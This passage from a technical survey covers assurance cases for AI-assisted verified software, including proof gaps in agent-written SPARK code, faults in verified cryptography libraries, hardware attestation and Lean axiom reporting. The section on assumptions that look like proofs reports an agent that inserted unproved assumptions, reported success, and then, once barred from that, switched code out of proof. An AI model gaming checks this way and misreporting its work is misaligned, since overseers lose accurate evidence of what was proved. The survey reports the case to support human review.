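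Philipp therefore labels each module by the evidence that supports it. "Proven" means that GNATprove discharged its proof obligations. "Validated" means that the module passed an automatic check other than a proof, such as comparing its output with published answers or looking for signs that its running time depends on secret data. "Tested" means that somebody ran it against an independent implementation. The last two count as testing in the sense used above.

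| Module | Proven | Validated | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption | Computes the specified function | Published answers, timing | None |
| ML-KEM (post-quantum key agreement) | No run-time errors | Published answers, timing | None |
| FrodoKEM (another scheme for key agreement) | No run-time errors | Published answers, timing | None |
| TLS 1.3 and messaging client | No run-time errors | Published answers | OpenSSL, matrix.org |
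| SSH transport (encrypted remote login) | No run-time errors | None | OpenSSH |

He estimates that the agents cut the labour needed by a factor of 20 to 40, but calls this figure illustrative. It rests on one comparison, in which a junior developer spent about six weeks on FrodoKEM and supervising the agents took about six hours.

### Defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, which pack different numbers of bits into each coefficient of a message. The agent's encoder always packed two bits, which is right only for the smallest size. GNATprove discharged every proof obligation, and the code matched the published answers for the smallest size. Only the published answers for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. GNATprove had proved only the absence of run-time errors, so although Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, it may be more accurate to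 say that nobody had specified the encoding in a form GNATprove could check.

The SSH module had a subtler defect. Both computers in an SSH connection calculate their encryption keys from the same ingredients, and the order matters. K is a shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that identifies which key to make:

- The standard requires HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id).
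- The agent wrote HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

GNATprove discharged all 1,190 obligations for the module, but none of them concerned the order. The opening handshake also worked, because it depends on H and not on the finished keys. The first encrypted packet failed when Philipp's module connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation from other developers. Testing the module against a copy of itself would not have revealed the error, because both sides would have calculated the same wrong keys.

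These are defects that another check happened to catch, and nobody knows how many remain.

### Assumptions that look like proofs

An agent can also assume a property it was supposed to prove, without telling anybody. Early in the work on ML-KEM, the agent could not prove some obligations, so it inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. Philipp caught this in review and told the agent not to use the instruction for that purpose. The agent then began marking code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes it from proof. He couldn't ban that setting because some code needs it, such as the code that opens network connections, so he relies on written instructions and human review to prevent its misuse.

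A script could list every place where either instruction appears and stop the build if the list differs from one that a person has approved. Both instructions would still be allowed, and each approved entry would go into the assurance case as an assumption.

Philipp gives the trust base of the whole collection under five headings:

- The specifications match the published standards.
- The code has no timing leaks that his tools missed.
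- The code outside SPARK, which supplies random numbers and network connections, behaves as its interface describes.
- The compiler translates the program faithfully.
- The tools, the published answers and the agent-written tests are sound.

The agent-written tests deserve particular suspicion because an agent that misreads a standard can put the same mistake into the code and the test, and the test will still pass. Philipp did not audit the tests separately, and describes the trials against other people's software as the independent safeguard. As the table shows, several modules had no such trial.

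The list is candid but, like L3M's, it is a single list for everything. It gives Linux as the source of random numbers, but the messaging client runs without a general-purpose operating system, so a reader can't tell where the client's random numbers come from.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most of Philipp's five headings are assumptions, but the reasons for believing them are of different sorts. Tan classifies the conditions behind a guarantee by the evidence for them:

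- Proof: there is a mathematical proof, such as one that a proof checker has accepted.
- Empirical: data supports the condition, with some statistical uncertainty.
- Organizational: a person or body with the necessary authority has made a recorded decision.
- Engineering: review, testing, independent implementation or a history of use supports the condition, but nobody has proved it.

Tan calls only the first kind "discharged" and describes the others as satisfied with stated evidence. Organizational evidence is easy to overrate. The head of engineering's signature on a specification shows that she approved it, but she may still have missed something.

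### Formalization fidelity

Tan distinguishes two ways a checked result can be wrong. The checker may be unsound, meaning that it accepts something that doesn't meet the specification. Or the specification may lack formalization fidelity, meaning that it fails to capture the requirement people had in mind. The refund guard that ignored delivery charges had the second problem, so a better checker would not have helped.

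Engineers can sometimes prove that a checker is sound, but they usually can't prove a specification's fidelity to the requirement, because the requirement is in ordinary language and a proof would need a formal one. They can instead trace the specification clause by clause, try it on examples, or ask someone else to derive it independently. The exception is a requirement that is already formal, such as a machine-readable data format. For this reason, Philipp would like standards bodies to publish formal specifications. If SSH had had one, the swapped ingredients would have shown up as a failed obligation.

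Tan works out how much a lack of fidelity can cost. Suppose an AI system does a recurring task that people used to do, a perfectly sound checker admits some of its results, and the rejected cases go to a fallback that does as well on them as the old process would have. Let a be the share of cases that the checker admits, q the old process's error rate on those same cases, and γ the share of admitted results that meet the specification but not the requirement. The success rate then changes by

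a × (q − γ)

If the checker admits 80% of cases, the old process got 2% of those cases wrong, and γ is 3%, then the new process's overall error rate is 0.8 percentage points higher, even though the checker never makes a mistake. In practice, γ may be impossible to measure, and approving the specification does not make γ zero.

### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of part of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. The work had 17 units. In one, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generates the geometry. Conventional software handled six, including the stress calculation. In four, Tan accepted or rejected AI drafts, and in the other six, Tan made the judgement with AI advice.

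A conventional program measured the generated geometry and would accept it only if it passed all 23 checks. The geometry passed at the first attempt. Nobody had proved this program sound. Tan relied on a code review and on earlier trials, which included 15 deliberately faulty shapes that the program correctly rejected. Tan acknowledges that Claude's single success is almost no evidence of its reliability. With n = 1, the exact formula above gives an upper limit of 95% on the failure rate.

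None of the four stress criteria passed. The software divides the structure into a mesh of small elements, and the calculated stress can depend on their size. Tan had therefore required the stress to settle as the mesh got finer, as well as to stay below a limit. The rule for the flanges (the spar's flat top and bottom plates) left out the clamped end of the spar, where a peak in stress might never settle. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the model applies the load. It rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals between the last two meshes, a change of 25.9% when the rule allowed 5%. The final figure was only about half the permitted 469, but because it had not settled, Tan referred the four criteria to engineering judgement.

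Tan had approved this rule, but it did not suit the structure. The mismatch was visible because the rule was fixed before the run. When Tan afterwards looked only at the middle of the flange, the stress changed by just 0.2%. Tan reported that figure but did not rewrite the rule to match it or change the verdict. The stress in the stiffeners had not settled either, and a similar exclusion did not fix that.

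The study was a single run, and Tan designed the framework, approved the criteria and made the judgements. It is good evidence that an engineer can keep records like these through a real piece of work. Finding out whether the records make the work safer would require a comparison with projects that don't keep them.

### Whether three labels are enough

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a finer classification in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and identified seven families of evidence: empirical, comparative, model-based, expert-derived, formal, operational and mechanistic (evidence about a model's internal workings). The families overlap on purpose, so a trial that compares two models is both empirical and comparative.

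A list like that helps people find evidence they have forgotten to collect. For a reader deciding how far to rely on a result, three labels seem to be enough, as long as each entry includes its details. A red-team exercise and a year of incident logs both count as tests, but they differ in whose behaviour they sampled and how failures came to light, so the case should record these details for each. Lee and colleagues found that many AI safety cases do not specify how independent, complete, recent or reproducible their evidence is, and adding more labels would not supply that information.

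The label "assumed" most needs subdividing, because it covers both trust in a random number generator that experts have studied for years and a hope that staff will read what they approve. Tan's engineering and organizational categories help because they require the author to give either a technical reason or the name of the person who decided.

Some evidence falls between proof and test, such as Kang and Jackson's Alloy search, which was exhaustive only up to a chosen size. It seems best to call such a result tested and to state the size. If a deterministic function has only 256 possible inputs and the developers try them all, the test is as conclusive as a proof for that version of the program, but the case should still explain how they know.

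### Why a single score misleads

Tan argues that the different guarantees in an assurance case are not points on one scale, although managers and customers often want one figure for the whole case. One guarantee may be a statement about every admitted result, another a statement about the error rate in a population, and another a record that an authorised person made a decision. A proof does not automatically outrank a test, because the proof may concern a much narrower property.

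Suppose a company had scored Philipp's SSH module by giving it one point for each obligation discharged and one for each packet that OpenSSH decrypted correctly. Before the trial with OpenSSH, the module would have scored 1,190 out of 1,190. After the first encrypted packet failed, it would have scored 1,190 out of 1,191, or 99.9%, although it could not exchange encrypted packets with OpenSSH. In an average, success on some properties makes up for failure on others, but a claim needs all of its supporting properties to hold at once.

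Some test results can be added because they are failure rates per request. For example, if a claim fails only when one of two components fails, and tests limit each component's failure rate to 0.1% of the same requests, then the claim fails on at most 0.2% of them, once the tester has adjusted the confidence levels as described earlier. Nobody has measured a comparable rate for assumptions such as "the specification means what we intended" or "the administrator will not take a bribe", so they can't be added to this total.

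Stating a probability for each assumption can help whoever approves the system, since they have to combine the proofs, test results and assumptions somehow. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the specification misses something important, writing that down lets other people challenge it. But the figure is an opinion, and it should stay beside the assumption it refers to. If the assessor combines it with a test result and publishes only the combined figure, readers can't tell which part came from data, and they can't redo the calculation if they disagree about the assumption.

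## Cryptography, keys and attested hardware

Many assurance cases assume in a single line that their cryptography is secure. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents and assumes that the system's cryptographic primitives (basic building blocks such as hash functions, ciphers and signature schemes) "are not broken". A line like that combines at least five assumptions, which can fail separately and need different evidence.

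Suppose the refund shop keeps a log of every refund its model proposes and every decision its guard makes. A small log service signs each record with a secret key, using ECDSA, a common signature scheme, on the elliptic curve P-256. The shop claims that, for ten years, an auditor with the matching public key will notice if anyone has altered a record. Its case could replace the single line with these entries:

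| What the claim needs | What the case might state |
|---|---|
| The mathematical problem is hard | With published methods and ordinary computers, forging a P-256 signature or finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash takes about 2¹²⁸ steps |
| The shop uses the scheme as its security definition requires | The log relies on outsiders being unable to sign new records, and never uses a signature to identify a record |
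| The code is right | The library, its version and the code path that runs on the shop's processors, with the proofs and tests that cover them |
| Keys and random numbers are sound | Where the shop generated the key, which programs can ask for signatures, and how the auditor obtained the public key |
| The choice stays good long enough | Auditors need the 2026 records until 2036, and the shop will protect them with a post-quantum signature before 2030 |

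### The problem and the definition

Cryptographers believe that ECDSA signatures are hard to forge, but nobody has proved it. They believe it because decades of public attempts have found no attack on P-256 much faster than 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. The assurance case should name the curve because "elliptic-curve signatures" also includes curves small enough to break.

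Under the usual definition of a secure signature scheme, an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages they like still can't sign a new one. The definition allows a message to have more than one valid signature. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and anyone can turn it into a second valid signature for the same message, (r, n − s), where n is a public constant of the curve. A log that detects duplicates by comparing signatures would therefore count the same record twice if it received both.

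Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that libcrux, a library discussed below, accepted both forms, and treats this as a vulnerability. Whether it matters depends on the application. Bitcoin's rules require the form with the smaller s, because a second signature could change a transaction's identifier. The refund shop can accept either form, as long as its record identifiers don't depend on the signature.

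Many ciphers need a nonce, a number that the sender must never use twice with the same key. Symbolic Software found that hpke-rs, an encryption library, kept its message counter in 32 bits. In the version that people run, the counter returned to zero without an error after about 4.3 billion messages and began to repeat nonces, which can expose the messages. A service sending 1,000 messages a second would reach that point in about 50 days, while a small shop never would. An assurance case can include the condition that the key is replaced well before the counter runs out.

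### Faults in formally verified libraries

The shop didn't write its signature code, so it needs a reason to believe the code is correct. A machine-checked proof is strong evidence for the parts of the library it covers. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines how far the proofs extend in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen (called CE Labs in the paper's current version). It reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in the formal specifications and proofs. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, a security company that first published most of the findings in blog posts sharply critical of Cryspen.

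One of the nine came to light in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that the same starting value produced different keys and signatures on two kinds of ARM computer. Libcrux used a special processor instruction where there was one, and elsewhere used ordinary code that was unverified and wrong. According to GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025), this code corrupted hashes and led to invalid signatures. An auditor could reject a log signed on such a machine even if nobody had tampered with it. Another fault, in how different versions of the code ordered bytes, stopped some users of the messaging app Signal from decrypting messages.

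Two of the nine affected how libcrux checks signatures made with ML-DSA, a post-quantum scheme. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) explains that a verifier must reject a signature if any of its coefficients is too large. For one parameter set, libcrux used a limit of 1,048,380 instead of 524,092. The signature format cannot hold a coefficient above 524,288, so the check could never reject anything. Honest signers don't produce signatures with oversized coefficients, but a dishonest signer could make one that libcrux accepts and other libraries reject. The shop and its auditor might then disagree about the same record. The post does not demonstrate a forgery by someone without the key.

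The running code was correct in the other four cases, but the mathematics around it was wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes three of them, all in the ML-KEM key-agreement scheme. One step multiplies a number x by q = 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. To round correctly, one adds half the divisor first:

- The standard requires ⌊(qx + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.
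- The specification had ⌊(qx + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋.

For x = 0 and d = 1, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 832. The running code used the correct formula, so no sound checker could have proved that the code met this specification. The error could remain because the build system accepted that part of the argument without checking it.

A second specification omitted a step of the encryption. One module contained a supposed proof that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, would always fit in a single bit. The build system did not check that module by default because it was slow to verify, yet the project's status table listed it as fully verified. The remaining error was in the formal description of some processor instructions used by ML-DSA. It defined the product of x and y as x times x. Nobody had proved the rules that other proofs would use to reason about that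 product.

Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the five types of failure into which Kobeissi sorts the thirteen:

- A processor-specific instruction behaves differently from the model used in the proofs.
- Code that calls a verified function leaves out a required check or mishandles an error.
- A specification is consistent but omits something that real applications need, such as a single valid signature for each message.
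- Code that joins verified parts together contains a mistake.
- The specification or the proof is wrong, often in a module that the build system accepts without checking.

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon Web Services' verified cryptography. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, however, Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of its libraries, runs them on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. The ICMC talk *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026) describes how the verification of mlkem-native, which Amazon's library uses, still missed certain integer overflows. But customers can consult Amazon's records to see what the proofs cover.

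### Cryspen's reply

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, answered the first batch of findings before Symbolic Software published the errors in the specifications and proofs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. If "verified code" means running code covered by a completed proof, none of the thirteen findings seems to contradict him. But someone who buys a verified library also relies on the specification.

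Bhargavan acknowledged that the proofs cover only the modules Cryspen has verified, and that users must also trust the compiler, the proof tools and the system libraries. The compiled program has no proven protection against side channels, such as running times that reveal secrets. He also said that libcrux was still a pre-release, and asked people to talk to the developers before relying on it.

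He described the history of HACL*, an older library whose code libcrux reuses. HACL* has about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified source and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years of use, its developers found two errors in the specifications they were proving the code against. Users more often found errors in the connecting code, despite its small size. This matches Kobeissi's count and is also evidence that completed proofs have worked well on the code they cover.

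The two sides disagree about whether Cryspen was running its proofs. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must pass verification before the developers merge any change to the repository. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no script or configuration that ever switched on checking for the slow modules. Its account is more convincing on this point because it gives file names and settings that anyone can look up.

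Cryspen fixed the faults in signature checking on 4 March 2026. GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a copy of an earlier Cryspen security advisory, credits Kobeissi with first reporting two other faults. The libcrux documentation labels each component to show whether most of its code is unverified, comes from HACL* or has its own proofs. It refers readers to more detailed notes for the specific properties.

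### What to cite for a library

A label on a whole component is still too broad for the refund shop's case, which needs to cover the signing function on the shop's own server. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) is more specific. It describes an AI system that wrote the proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99, and states that the proofs start from a fixed set of trusted axioms and cover the portable version of the code, but not the faster versions for particular processors. If the shop's server selects one of those faster versions, the proofs don't cover the code it runs.

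In its *Trust boundary and review guide* for Jolt, a piece of cryptographic software, a16z crypto warns that the theorem does not establish which branch of the program runs, so anyone who builds on Jolt must use the intended settings. Translating source code into the proof language can also lose security properties, as *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) demonstrated for hax, the tool that Cryspen uses.

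Where no proof applies, the shop can cite tests. Each test in Symbolic Software's *Crucible* checks an ML-KEM or ML-DSA implementation for a known type of mistake, and the company ran the tests on 15 implementations. A blogger, bshastry, compared five ML-KEM libraries about 181 million times and found no disagreement. Bulk comparison is good at finding mistakes that affect many inputs, like the wrong hashes on ARM computers. It could easily miss a mistake that appears only on an input specially constructed by an attacker, and it can't reveal one that all five libraries share.

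### Keys and random numbers

A correct signature program gives no protection if an attacker can guess the key. The paper on AI-written proofs describes how developers of the Debian operating system made keys guessable by changing OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. Signatures made with a guessable key pass every ordinary test, so the assurance case has to explain where the randomness used to generate the key came from.

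It also helps to say how much randomness a flaw removed. Symbolic Software found that libcrux discarded five bits when generating keys for another signature scheme, Ed25519, which left 2²⁵¹ possible starting values instead of 2²⁵⁶. This departs from the standard, but Symbolic Software acknowledges that 2²⁵¹ values are still too many for anyone to search.

The case has to describe who can use the key. A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the key asked for it. If the shop's agent can run commands on the server that holds the key, it may be able to sign anything. Storing the key in a separate hardware module stops people copying it, but the module will sign anything an authorised program sends. The list of authorised programs, and the administrators who can change it, therefore belong in the trusted base.

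The auditor also needs the right public key. If the shop delivers the key in the same folder as the log, someone who rewrites the log can sign it with a new key and replace the public key too. The auditor should get the key some other way, preferably before any dispute arises.

### How long the choice has to last

A large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA secret key from the public key. Hash functions would be much less vulnerable, because the known quantum attacks on them offer a far smaller advantage. Replacements for ECDSA and similar schemes already exist. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards, which, as Cryspen noted at the time, cover key agreement (ML-KEM) and signatures (ML-DSA and SLH-DSA).

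In a draft transition plan that November, NIST proposed to discourage the weaker RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2030 and to disallow both families of methods after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in March 2025 to move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and everything else by 2035. These dates are deadlines for changing systems, not predictions of when a quantum computer will break them. P-256 is not among the weaker keys, but the refund shop needs its 2026 records until 2036, and NIST's proposed schedule would disallow the signature method before then. A case should cite the schedule in force when somebody signs it off, because agencies revise these dates.

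Secrecy is more urgent than signing. An attacker can copy encrypted records today and decrypt them whenever a suitable computer becomes available. Suppose the records must stay secret for x years after the shop creates them, replacing the encryption will take y years, and the computer arrives in z years. Some records will become readable too early if

x + y > z

The shop needs ten years of secrecy and three years to replace the system, so it has a problem if the computer arrives within 13 years. Nobody knows when the computer will arrive, so the case should state the arrival time it assumes and who chose it.

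Signatures are at risk once a quantum computer can break ECDSA. An attacker with such a computer in 2035 could work out the shop's old private key and sign a false record dated 2026. The shop can prepare by signing the whole log again with ML-DSA while ECDSA is still sound, or by giving a dated hash of the log to someone outside the company. An auditor who later relies on that hash no longer has to trust ECDSA for those records, but does have to trust SHA-256 and the honesty and care of whoever holds the hash.

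### What a hash chain shows

Logs often link their records so that nobody can change one record without disturbing the rest. If rᵢ is the i-th record, H a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, the log service computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Each hash depends on its record and on the hash before it. If somebody changes the third record, h₃ and every later hash change. An auditor who saved the latest hash last month can recompute the chain up to that point and compare the two hashes. If they match, nobody has altered, removed or reordered those records since then, as long as SHA-256 is sound.

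The auditor cannot tell from the hash chain whether the records were true when the log service wrote them, or whether the log is complete. If a faulty guard records a $500 refund as $50, the chain preserves the wrong amount. If someone issues a refund by hand on the payment company's website, it never enters the log. If someone deletes the newest records, the remaining chain is still valid, and the auditor can detect the deletion only with a hash from one of the deleted records.

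Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a similar log for AI agents that run on people's own computers. The system, PunkGo, arranges the hashes in a tree, so an auditor can check one record among 10,000 with 448 bytes of hashes. Zhang claims completeness for actions that pass through PunkGo's permission check, so the claim, like Bhattarai and Vu's theorem about guards, depends on there being no route around the check.

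When an agent runs a program, PunkGo records the result hash and output size that the agent reports. Zhang does not trust the agent, so for these values the log can establish only what the agent reported. Zhang calls the PunkGo kernel, the trusted core that writes the log, "verified", but leaves its machine-checked verification to future work, so its correctness is still an assumption, supported by tests.

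PunkGo also doesn't protect against someone with full control of the computer, who can stop the kernel, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree. A dishonest log service could keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Both would pass every check, and the auditors would discover the problem only by comparing hashes. PunkGo can export its hashes, but Zhang has not yet built the system for comparing them.

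The refund shop's case should therefore state who holds copies of the hash outside the company and how often they receive a new one. To check that the log is complete, the shop could compare it each month with the payment company's statement. A refund that bypassed the guard would appear on the statement but not in the log.

### Attestation

Zhang suggests protected hardware as part of the defence against someone who controls the computer. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted and separate from the operating system, and can send other people an attestation, a signed statement about which software is running there. A typical exchange has three steps:

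1. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
2. The chip signs a report containing that number, the version of its firmware, and a hash of the software it loaded.
3. The customer checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, using the manufacturer's certificates, and that the hash and the firmware version are ones the customer has agreed to accept.

This is useful when someone else runs the computer. For example, a company can check what is running on a cloud server before sending it confidential documents for a model to read. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole AI agents in a system called Omega. Omega uses an AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), both of which have protected modes. Its reports identify the model, the agent's code and the other components that influence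 what the agent does.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that the software behaves well. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* similarly says that attestation gives people grounds for believing a statement but doesn't make it true. A model's hash stays the same when the model obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a document. Omega therefore also checks each agent's actions against a policy. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves according to its measurement once Omega has validated it, and they do not try to defend against its later compromise.

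A protected virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500 of them. Omega therefore puts many agents into one virtual machine, instead of giving each its own, and keeps them apart with its own monitor and runtime. This adds the monitor and runtime to the trusted base, so a claim that one agent can't read another's data depends on that software as well as on the chips.

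Three other dependencies remain in any claim based on attestation:

- **The chip maker.** Customers can't inspect the design of the chip or how the manufacturer protects its signing keys. Omega depends on two manufacturers, and a serious fault at either could expose the data.
- **Firmware.** Manufacturers fix faults by issuing new versions, so someone has to keep the list of acceptable versions up to date. Whoever maintains that list, and the list of acceptable software hashes, can decide what passes the check.
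- **Physical custody.** The keys are inside a machine that somebody can open.

### Physical access to the server

Bodea and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the cloud provider's ordinary software, but exclude physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. Omega is meant to protect a customer from the provider's remote administrators, but its guarantee does not cover a technician who can open the server. Since the provider employs both, describing the customer as "protected from the cloud provider" would overstate the guarantee.

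In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on attested hardware, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated servers and showed that an attacker could use these keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU protection as well. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks are outside the scope of their products' protection. A customer who relied on attestation for protection against everyone at the data centre was therefore assuming something the manufacturers had not promised.

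Someone who steals an attestation key from one machine can use it elsewhere to sign a report that a program is running under protection, when it is running on an ordinary computer where the thief can read everything. If a customer accepts reports from any genuine chip, guarding the server they meant to use is not enough, because the claim depends on the physical custody of every such chip, including one that an attacker bought secondhand.

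The customer can narrow the assumption by accepting reports only from particular processors in a data centre with controlled access. The case then names whoever runs the data centre as a party it depends on. Customers may have hoped to avoid that dependence by using attestation. If the refund shop moved its guard to the cloud, its entry might read: "Attestation shows that version 4.2 of the guard was running on one of these twelve processors, with approved firmware, provided the manufacturer's keys are safe and nobody has physically tampered with any of the twelve."

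## Provers, compilers and the running program

Attestation can show that the refund shop's server is running version 4.2 of the guard, but not that the proof about the guard applies to that file. The developers proved a theorem about a mathematical model of their source code, whereas the server runs machine code, together with libraries, a configuration file and stored data. The theorem is true of the server only if every step in between preserves its meaning:

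| Step | What the shop relies on |
|---|---|
| Checking the proof | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs |
| Starting points | Every axiom that the proof uses is true |
| Modelling the code | The model behaves as the source code does |
| Compiling | The machine code behaves as the source code does |
| Libraries | Code from other people does what the proof assumes |
| Building | The build machine used the reviewed source, the intended compiler and the intended settings |
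| Deploying | The server's configuration and data meet the theorem's conditions |

Each row is an assumption unless the developers have found a way to check it.

### Axioms and omitted proofs

Lean's kernel checks every proof, whatever software or AI model found it, but the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. skybrian's *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* quotes the Lean developers' explanation that the proof exploited a fault in how the kernel handled certain data type definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. A program that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a kernel bug, so this risk probably grows as AI tools write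 more proofs. An assurance case should state the kernel version, and somebody should recheck the proof after a fix like this one.

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones: `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that isn't empty. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those used to prove other theorems it relies on. Lean's reference manual describes the standard three as benign and tells readers to check that no others appear.

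A developer who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean then accepts the unproved statement by means of an axiom called `sorryAx`. Suppose the shop's developers left one lemma unproved, several files away from the main theorem. The report on the main theorem might read:

```
'guard_rejects_unapproved' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx, Quot.sound]
```

According to the manual, the check marks that indicate a successful proof still appear beside a theorem that depends on a missing lemma. A reviewer can find the problem in the axiom report, although the report doesn't identify the lemma.

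In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) found omissions of this kind in published software while studying two programs that check how many solutions a logical formula has. One had a correctness proof in Lean, but the archived version of the proof depended on two unproved lemmas from a library. They proved what was needed directly, without having to change the program. The other program had no correctness proof, and it reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates. The incomplete proof was still better evidence than no proof, but readers should have been told about the two lemmas.

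### What native evaluation adds

Some proofs depend on a calculation too long for the kernel to carry out, because the kernel applies definitions one small step at a time. With the command `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the answer was "true". The kernel then uses the answer without checking it.

*Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to prove an inequality about any eleven positive numbers. The proof requires more than 40,000 comparisons between coefficients, along with checks on 606 matrices. The axiom report for the final theorem lists the three standard axioms and 1,215 more from native evaluation, but no `sorryAx`.

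The figure of 1,215 overstates the number of separate assumptions, because all of the extra axioms rest on the assumption that Lean's compiled code computes what the definitions require. But a single compiler fault could make one of them false, and anyone can prove anything from a false axiom. An assurance case could cover them all with one entry that describes the software behind them. Fichte and Szeider, who also use native evaluation, provide a good model for that entry. They trust Lean's compiler and runtime, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and fast replacements for library functions that nobody has proved equivalent to the originals. They also trust that their precompiled checker matches the definitions the kernel examined. Some of their certificates take up more than 30 gigabytes, so the program reads them from disk in blocks, and Fichte and Szeider trust it to return each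 block exactly once.

Guo and colleagues also published two Python programs that repeat the calculations without Lean and take less than ten seconds in total. If a fault in Lean's compiler caused a wrong answer, the Python programs would be unlikely to give the same one. Lean's kernel checks the argument that connects the calculations to the inequality, but the Python programs don't.

Lean's main mathematical library does not allow native evaluation. Whether an assurance case should allow it depends partly on what is already in its trusted base. The agent runtime L3M runs as compiled Lean code, so its developers already rely on Lean's compiler, and using native evaluation in a proof would add little to what they trust. For Baek's work on financial contracts, described below, native evaluation would have added a compiler to a trusted base that otherwise had none.

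### Gaps in the axiom report

The axiom report comes from an ordinary program, which can miss things. In March, Morrison and Wieser (2025) discussed a Lean theorem stating that a number called `one` equals 2. Its report listed only the axiom for native evaluation, omitting something else that a substitution in the compiled code depended on. In May, Wieser, GasStationManager and Zhu (2025) discussed a tool meant to reject proofs with extra axioms. Zhu pointed out that the tool collected axioms with a function that could return an empty list when a proof was incomplete. Rute (2025) proposed a separate checker that would not rely on the report, which he regarded as user-interface code with possible bugs.

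Baek (2026), in *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics*, reports another gap, still open at the time of writing. The command can omit axioms that a proof depends on through data types defined in an imported file. The kernel still checks such proofs correctly, but someone reading the command's output may not learn what the proofs assume.

Baek therefore uses two other checks. A script follows the references from each of the library's 102,116 definitions and theorems, and fails if it reaches any axiom outside the standard three. Then a program called leanchecker reads the compiled library in a separate process and has the kernel check every declaration again. This would catch a declaration that had avoided the kernel the first time. It uses the same kernel, though, so it could repeat a mistake like the one that let the Collatz "disproof" through. Finding such a mistake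 would take a second, independently written kernel.

### From source code to a model

Provers usually work on a model of a program. If a tool generates the model from the source code, the tool becomes part of the trusted base. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used two such tools, Charon and Aeneas, to verify 16,700 lines of Rust code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. Charon extracts a simplified form of the program from the Rust compiler, and Aeneas translates that into Lean.

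Baek avoided this step. Ethereum is a blockchain whose computers all run small programs called contracts, in the form of compiled bytecode that nobody can patch. An untrusted program proposes a structured reading of the bytecode, and Lean's kernel checks the reading against the actual bytes. The trust assumptions in the two projects therefore differ:

| Step | Ho and colleagues | Baek |
|---|---|---|
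| Proof checker | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel |
| Beyond the kernel | Native evaluation, and hand-written descriptions of some library functions and processor instructions | The three standard axioms |
| Translation | Charon and Aeneas | None, because the kernel checks the reading |
| Compiler for the verified program | The Rust compiler | None, because the proof is about the compiled bytes |
| Machine | The platform meets the Rust toolchain's expectations | Baek's model of Ethereum is accurate |
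| Use | Callers meet the stated conditions and build for the covered processors | The bytes are those on the blockchain, and the theorem's conditions hold there |

Baek's shorter list doesn't mean everyone should verify machine code. Ho and colleagues wanted proofs that engineers could maintain as the source code changed, which matters much less for a contract that can never change.

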